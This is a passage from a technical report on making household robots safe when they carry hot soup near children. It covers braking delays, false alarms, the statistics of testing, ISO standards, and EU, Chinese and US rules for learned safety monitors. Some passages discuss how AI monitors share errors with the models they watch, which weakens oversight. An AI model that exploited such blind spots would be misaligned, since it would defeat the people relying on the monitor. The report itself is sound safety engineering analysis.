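| Motors respond | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Robot brakes from 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m/s² | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| Total | 1.45 s | 2.38 s |

The camera and motor delays come from measurements in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The second row follows from the analysis of the policy π0.5 in *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If the child starts running just after the network has begun a calculation, the robot cannot react until the next one is finished. The worst delay is therefore the time for one calculation plus the interval between calculations. On the fast processor, this is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 seconds. If the robot started a new calculation only once a second,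 the worst delay would be 1.08 seconds.

Ljubičić, Gregorc and Petrić (2025), in *Sex- and Age-Specific Characteristics of Running Performance*, timed 405 children sprinting over ten metres. Three-year-olds ran at 2.8 to 2.9 m/s and six-year-olds at 3.8 to 3.9 m/s, well above the 2 m/s assumed earlier for the switching distance. At 2.9 m/s, a child covers 4.2 metres in 1.45 seconds and 6.9 metres in 2.38 seconds. The child would be slower from a standing start in a kitchen, but even at a walking pace of 1.25 m/s would cover 1.8 metres before the faster robot stops. Calculations for industrial robots commonly assume an adult's walking speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses 1.6 m/s, so a person comes 0.85 metres closer in the 0.53 seconds its robot arm needs to react and stop. A sprinting six-year-old would cover about two metres in that time.

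Braking takes up more than two thirds of the faster robot's budget. Eliminating every other delay would save 0.45 seconds, whereas halving the robot's speed would save 0.5 seconds and require no new hardware. Braking harder could spill the soup. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) offers a partial solution, software that models the liquid as a pendulum and repeatedly computes the fastest stop that keeps it inside the container, tilting the container if that helps. A real arm carrying water stopped quickly without spilling. The method assumes the liquid is not sloshing relative to the container when the stop begins, so it might not work if the child has just bumped the arm.

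### When danger is rare

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 trips turned dangerous, and about one alarm in seven was real. If only 10 of 10,000 trips turn dangerous, the same monitor still catches 9 of them but raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

If a robot makes two trips a day, a family gets a false alarm about every ten days, which is bearable, but a real one only about every year and a half. By then they may have learned to ignore the alarms. A company with 10,000 such robots would have to deal with about 1,000 false alarms a day to find 18 real ones.

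We can also use these numbers to calculate the last term of the risk equation. If 60% of the nine real alarms come in time and the response works in 80% of those cases, the monitor prevents 4.3 burns. If one false stop in 500 spills soup on the child, as in the earlier example, the false alarms cause one new burn, and the total falls from ten burns to 6.7. If more than one false stop in about 116 burned her, the household would be safer without the monitor.

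Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain so many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluates a detector for language-model agents on a set in which 87% of runs failed, and nearly all its alarms were correct. With the same detection and false alarm rates, only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, 6% if 1% failed, and 0.6% if 0.1% failed.

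Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it responds to each alarm by starting the task again. Stopping a failing attempt immediately saves time worth about 0.23 restarts, while a false alarm wastes about 1.24. With 6.3 successes for every failure, a perfect detector breaks even at a false alarm rate of

0.23 / (1.24 × 6.3) = 2.9%

In the two main settings, the limit on the false alarm rate was 2.0% to 3.3%. The monitor that watched for a lack of movement had a rate of about 7%, so ignoring it would have lost less time. But this calculation leaves out injuries. If a burn is as bad as 1,000 interrupted trips, preventing 3.3 burns easily justifies 500 interruptions.

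### Common causes

A designer might add a second detector to catch what the first one misses. Suppose the policy overlooks the child on one trip in 1,000, and so does the monitor. If their misses are independent, both overlook her once in a million trips. But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) points out that multiplying the rates is valid only under independence. Suppose instead that 10% of each system's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as steam on a shared camera:

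P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

Both systems now overlook her once in 10,000 trips, a hundred times as often. Improving the monitor in every other respect would barely help, because almost all the remaining misses come from the steam.

Machine-safety engineers already allow for redundant parts failing together from a shared cause. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conservative common-cause factor of 10% for redundant parts that have passed a separate check for shared causes. Neural networks may need a much higher figure. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two language-model agents running the same model failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. One agent passed its work to the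 other, which might explain some of the overlap, but failures were also strongly linked between agents that had no contact, and between models from different vendors.

Replacing the monitor's model with a more capable one may not restore the independence of its errors from those it is meant to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

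These results strengthen the case for giving the monitor its own distance sensor and a different kind of software, such as a simple rule for slowing down. Designers still have to test for independence, since a cupboard door could hide the child from both sensors. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes such a test for driverless freight trains. It compares the pixels that two detection channels rely on, and multiplies the channels' error rates only if the results support independence. Later design changes can make the monitor less independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a safety layer can no longer be assumed fault-free once it uses information from the learned layer.

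A fully separate monitor, however, cannot use the policy's internal features. A distance sensor cannot reveal that the policy has confused two bowls or is about to open the gripper, but the internal features might. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests a monitor that uses them. On a real robot running π0.5, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.84 and raised false alarms on 13% of successful runs. Each task had at most 14 failures, so the AUROC estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 1.00, which means the monitor could be mediocre or excellent.

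Access to internal features does not make a monitor's errors independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares 15 language models that judged the same claims. Classifiers trained on the models' internal features made errors that were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, and harder to detect. The soup robot would benefit from an internal monitor for cases where the policy is uncertain and a separate monitor for cases where it misses the child with high confidence.

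### What testing can show

Suppose a robot completes n independent trips without a dangerous event. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence makes that probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When no failures occur in testing, *Physical AI* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. To show with the same confidence that dangerous events occur on fewer than one trip in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trips without one. At two trips a day, that would take one household 41 years, or 100 households 150 days. If one event occurs, testers need about 47,000 trips in total. They also have to fix the number of trips in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

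To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous events, testers need 299 such events and the monitor must catch them all. A monitor that catches exactly 99% would do so just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). If the monitor misses one, testers need 473 events. At ten dangerous events per 10,000 trips, one household would take about 410 years to produce 299. Tests on real robots are far smaller, and catching 14 failures out of 14 would show only that a monitor catches at least 81% of failures.

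The events must also be independent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains that evidence for claims about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of runs. Similarly, 299 spills in one kitchen provide little evidence about other kitchens. A software update that changes the policy or the monitor also weakens the earlier evidence.

### Creating dangerous events on purpose

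Engineers create faults deliberately because they can't wait four centuries for a robot to fail or test a failing robot around real children. *Alpha* (2026) presents software that disturbs the perception, movements and data of a simulated arm controlled by a language model. *EAST* (2026) alters instructions, commands or timing in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a robot and its surroundings. It also verifies that each fault took effect, since a tester might otherwise credit the robot with surviving a fault that never reached it. The simulator by Nguyen and colleagues adds dropped objects and records what they hit.

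Simulations can also include human errors. In *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) let designers set how often simulated people in a hospital stray from the plan, for example because they are inattentive. Their software then estimates how likely the robot is to complete its mission. A mission fails if the robot's battery runs out or a person becomes too tired, so we can learn little about injuries from the results.

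Simulation can produce 299 dangerous events quickly, but their mix may differ from the mix in a real home. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of slipping bowls and 20% of overlooked children. If testers simulate equal numbers of both, it catches about 60% of events. If nine out of ten dangerous events at home involve an overlooked child, it catches only about 28%. Test trips with cold water in many homes would help engineers estimate how common each error is and find errors that nobody had thought to simulate.

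### Taking more risks because of the monitor

A monitor can change how people use the robot. A parent who used to stay in the kitchen may leave the room, or may let the robot carry soup while the child is playing instead of waiting until the child is in bed. Road-safety researchers call this risk compensation. In the example above, the monitor reduced ten burns to 6.7. If the family then let the robot carry soup past the child one and a half times as often, the number of burns would return to ten.

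A family that trusted the monitor might also stop letting the soup cool, which could make each burn more severe. *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Rice Porridge Spills* estimates that a 3 mm layer of porridge starts to cause superficial partial-thickness burns, which affect more than the outermost layer of skin, at about 70 °C, and that the injury is significantly worse at 75 °C. Soup on a child's skin may behave differently, so 70 °C is not a safe serving temperature. The model also suggests that wiping off a spill within the first few seconds can greatly reduce the injury, but a parent who had left the room could not do this.

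There is little direct evidence that users of service robots behave this way. In the corridor study by Stiber and colleagues, some returning visitors stopped watching the coffee robot. The researchers did not compare robots with and without a monitor, so familiarity alone could explain the change.

The evidence is clearer for makers, because some openly plan to use monitoring to relax other precautions. Shangguan and colleagues want failure prediction so that industrial robots can work at high speed. Agility plans to let Digit 5 work without barriers because it can detect people and respond to them. These trades may be reasonable, but they offset some of the safety the monitor provides. To find out how much is left, a manufacturer should compare burns per household as well as per trip, and record whether the robot's speed, its distance from children and the number of soup trips change once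 the monitor is installed.

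## What safety standards and laws require

A manufacturer that knows how many burns its monitor prevents still has to show that the robot is safe enough to sell. Machine-safety engineers have an established way to do this, but they developed it for machines whose behaviour can be specified in advance.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

The general standard for machinery, ISO 12100, begins with a list of hazards. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that designers then deal with each hazard in three steps, in a fixed order. They first remove or limit it by design, for example by letting the soup cool or fitting a lid. They then guard against any remaining hazard, for example with a sensor that stops the robot when someone comes close. They rely on instructions, such as a warning to keep children out of the kitchen,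 only after the first two steps, so a maker that could have fitted a lid is not allowed to print a warning instead. The guards need checking too, because a needless hard stop can also cause harm.

Engineers call a guard that depends on the robot's control system a safety function. It includes the whole path from the sensor through the software to the brake. The reliability it needs depends at least on how severe the injury would be, how long people are exposed and whether they could avoid it, according to Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*.

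ISO 13849, the main standard for such control systems, includes an example decision tree that turns these answers into a performance level from a to e. Suppose hot soup could scar the child for life, she is near the robot only briefly, and she could not get out of the way. The tree gives level d. If the soup is warm and a spill would cause only a slight injury, the tree gives level b. Cooling the soup therefore makes a spill less harmful and the electronics easier to certify.

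Inspectors typically review the design documents or source code and then test the machine. For sensors that detect people, they use standard test pieces. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe cylinders and cones that represent bodies or limbs, some covered in a black material that reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. A laser scanner passes if it detects the black cylinder at the required distance.

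Most of these tests come from industry and are designed for healthy adults who know the dangers of their workplace. Memmesheimer, Behnke and colleagues, including experts from a German occupational-safety institute and the certifier TÜV SÜD, had to adapt them for a library robot and two cleaning robots in public places. They also point out indirect hazards, such as a litter-collecting robot picking up someone's medical supplies, or knocking over a charcoal grill and scattering the embers. A sensor that measures only the distance to people would not prevent these accidents.

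### Dangerous failures per hour

Each performance level stands for a range of rates of dangerous failure per hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when someone needs it.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 years of continuous operation |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
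| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |

Designers reach the higher levels with reliable components, automatic self-tests and duplicate channels, so that one broken part does not disable the function. They also have to allow for causes that could make several channels fail together.

A learned monitor's miss rate measures something different from the failures in the table, which are events such as a dead sensor or a stuck relay. A neural network can overlook a child while every component works as intended. The standards address mistakes in ordinary software by regulating how engineers specify, write and test the program, rather than by calculating a failure rate. This approach only partly works for a learned network, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a child looks like in a camera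 image.

The units also differ. A miss rate is a share of dangerous events, so converting it to failures per hour depends on how often those events occur. That varies by household, so the same monitor can have very different hourly failure rates. In an earlier example, ten of 10,000 soup trips turned dangerous and the monitor missed one. If each trip takes 30 seconds, that is one miss in 83 hours of carrying soup, or 0.012 per hour, which is 12,000 times the upper limit for level d. But at two trips a day, 10,000 trips take almost 14 years. If the maker counts every hour of those years, the rate falls to 0.0000083 per hour, within the range for level b. In a home without children, it would be zero.

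Diagnostic coverage, another figure in ISO 13849, is easy to misread in the same way. It is the share of dangerous component failures that the machine's self-tests detect. A monitor that catches 90% of spills does not have 90% diagnostic coverage, because a spill is not a component failure.

*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) applied ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, to a field robot and found that its speed control, including the vision system, required performance level e. It hypothesised that this requirement did not directly affect the vision algorithms, because it concerned functional safety and not performance. On that view, a camera and computer could meet level e while running a network that misses one child in five, so a manufacturer would need separate evidence of how well the network detects children.

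### The revision of ISO 13482

The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, before learned policies were common, but it treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, according to a consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body. Manufacturers can make such decisions less likely or limit the harm they cause. BSI says a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, includes methods for testing the reliability of autonomous decisions.

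A revision of ISO 13482 is close to completion, but ISO does not appear to have published it. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, listed a final draft registered for formal approval. The certification company Intertek already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar announcement, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This shows that certifiers are preparing for the new edition, but not that it is in force.

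The new edition covers more robots than the old one. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), an earlier public draft of the new edition, applies to stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. It excludes toys, medical robots, robots faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots that have their own standards. The drafters removed the clauses on robots that carry people and added clauses on cybersecurity and using lifts. Several clauses are relevant to the soup robot, including those on extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads, and restarting after a stop. In a note, the drafters warn designers to consider whether data from other standards, such as those on how fast people approach a machine, are suitable for children and elderly people.

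The draft has a separate clause on autonomous decisions. The clause follows the order of ISO 12100, from safe design through protective measures to information for users, and ends with verification and validation. A mandatory annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. The maker of a robot with a self-monitor must therefore treat a wrong decision like any other hazard, and can't use the robot's intelligence to justify skipping the earlier steps.

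Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the draft revision sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of human-robot collaboration, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The objection is fair regarding how people and robots behave together over time, but the draft does set reliability requirements and includes an example of how to test braking distance.

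### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid that falls when its power fails needs more than a standard emergency stop. ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 for robots with "actively controlled stability", which need continuous control to stay upright. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, at least two stages behind the revision of ISO 13482, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

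The draft covers only industrial workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A balancing robot in a warehouse could therefore have a dedicated standard before one in a kitchen, where young children may be present. Another working draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots and recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots. It was at an even earlier stage in April 2026.

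### The European Union's machinery rules

ISO standards are voluntary, but following them can have legal effect. In the European Union, a maker that follows a standard officially recognised for this purpose can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO 13482 includes an annex that matches its clauses to the new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027.

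The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Software sold separately to perform such a function can be a safety component. Makers can assess many machines themselves, but the regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories. According to the European Parliament's summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". Another covers the same kind of system built into a machine. A robot maker therefore can't avoid outside assessment by developing the monitor itself, although the requirement applies only to the robot's learned safety system.

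Intertek (2025) argues that "self-evolving" behaviour includes any behaviour learned in training, whenever the learning took place. It rejects a narrower reading, under which the term would cover only software that keeps learning after the sale and would exclude a monitor whose weights no longer change. Intertek sells certification and would gain from the broader reading, but a maker that relies on the narrower one takes a legal risk. A passage quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows that the risk assessment must also cover hazards the maker can foresee from the intended evolution of such behaviour.

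These rules may not apply to household robots. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly an appliance, but it is much less clear whether a humanoid that cooks, tidies and carries soup is one. If it is, the same robot with the same monitor could need third-party assessment in a restaurant but not in a home with a child.

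### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines, but the EU changed this in July 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the rules for high-risk AI in certain uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

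Besides the delay, only some provisions of the AI Act will apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. There may therefore be about 18 months when a learned safety function needs third-party assessment but the detailed AI requirements for machinery do not yet apply. The arrangement for machinery does not cover a home robot that counts as an appliance, so its maker has to check the AI Act separately.

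The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component with what Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls a safety-focused test. A monitor that stops the robot near a child would probably still meet the definition, but one that only predicts whether the robot will fold the laundry on time probably would not.

### China and the United States

China has approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and simulation platforms for testing, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

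The standards' top speed of 0.5 m/s near people has attracted particular attention. *Beijing Daily*'s *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control standard, describes it both as a "suggested" maximum and as a safety "red line". "Suggested" is probably the accurate description. Gasgoo describes the perception standard as a recommended national standard, and its GB/T prefix marks it as voluntary. The speed limit therefore seems to be a recommendation in a voluntary standard, although a regulator or a large customer could make it binding. Even at that speed, the soup robot would need the three metres of clear space calculated earlier.

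Most of the other published figures concern performance. The robot should update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and grasp soft or fragile ones at least 85% of the time. E calls these figures minimums. They help buyers compare robots, but a robot could drop one bowl in ten and still meet the grasping targets. More safety rules may follow. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft guideline from August 2026 proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety governance and ethics.

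The United States has no federal law that requires a household robot to pass a safety assessment before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous product, companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and injured families can sue. Makers can have a robot certified to UL 3300, a voluntary standard for service robots, and retailers or insurers may require this. American industry has a separate series of safety standards for mobile robots, which does not apply to homes. A trade association completed the series in September 2026 by adding a standard on how companies should operate the robots safely, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

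### Whether to certify the monitor

Makers therefore have to decide whether the robot needs the learned self-monitor to be acceptably safe. If it does, the monitor is a safety function, and they have to show that it is reliable enough. Otherwise, simpler measures that do not depend on the monitor must make the robot safe.

A maker can test whether safety depends on the monitor by removing it from the risk assessment. If the remaining risk is still acceptable, safety does not depend on the monitor. If the maker then wants the robot to move faster or pass closer to a child because the monitor is running, safety does depend on it. Calling the monitor a convenience feature would not settle its legal status in the EU, because the legal definition depends on what the function is designed to do. A company that advertised its monitor as protection for children would struggle to argue that it had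 some other purpose.

Either way, the maker can present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For the soup robot, the two versions would differ as follows.

| Part of the safety case | The learned monitor is a safety function | Simpler measures make the robot safe |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The monitor catches enough dangerous errors, early enough | The risk is acceptable even if the policy and the monitor both fail |
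| Conditions of use | The homes, tasks and lighting that the tests represent | Fixed limits on temperature, speed and distance from people |
| Evidence of detection | Hundreds of independent dangerous events in many homes, with every miss reported | Tests of a separate distance sensor, including with child-sized test pieces |
| Evidence of reliability | The computer running the network meets the required performance level | The separate sensor, controller and brakes meet it |
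| After a software update | New tests of whatever the update could affect | Proof that the update cannot alter the protective measures |
| Main weakness | Situations missing from the tests | Dangers that simple sensors cannot detect |

Both versions need an analysis of how a command to stop could go wrong. *Physical AI* describes a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers ask what happens if a controller omits a command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for the wrong length of time. The soup robot might not stop for the child, might stop so hard that the soup spills, might stop too late, or might start again while she is still in front of it. The engineers then trace each case to a cause, such as a delayed camera image, but the method cannot guarantee that their model of the robot is complete.

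The best argument for certifying the learned monitor is that simple sensors miss too much. A distance sensor cannot detect that the robot is about to hand a scalding bowl to a toddler or put medicine beside a baby. Simple limits can also make a robot nearly useless. If it has to stop whenever a child is within three metres, it may never cross a family kitchen at dinner time, and the parents may look for a way to disable the limit. Where families will in practice rely on the monitor, it seems right for someone other than its maker to examine it.

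Even if a maker collects the roughly 300 dangerous events needed to support a 99% detection rate, there is no accepted way to convert the result into a performance level. IBF Solutions describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, as the first basis for developing safety functions that use AI. The report covers risk factors and methods, but a technical report doesn't set requirements that a maker could certify a robot against.

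Simpler measures avoid most of these problems. Inspectors already know how to test a speed limit, a distance sensor and a brake, and the maker can improve the policy every month without repeating those tests, as long as the update can't affect the protective system. But these measures have to deal with every serious hazard without help from the monitor. Where they can't, the maker has to drop the task, as 1X has done by keeping NEO away from hot, sharp and very heavy things.

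For a first generation of household robots, I think the simpler measures are the more credible basis for the safety case. A learned monitor can still run alongside them, but the safety case would not rely on it.

The robot can then gather the missing evidence without exposing anyone to more danger. Each time the simple controller stops the robot, the log records whether the learned monitor raised an alarm first. After several hundred such stops in many homes, the maker would know how often the monitor warns in time of dangers that a distance sensor can detect. The maker would still have to stage tests for dangers that the sensor cannot detect, such as the medicine beside the baby. *Physical AI* points out that evidence about a learned policy or a safety filter covers only that component, so inspectors would also have to judge the complete robot in its real surroundings.
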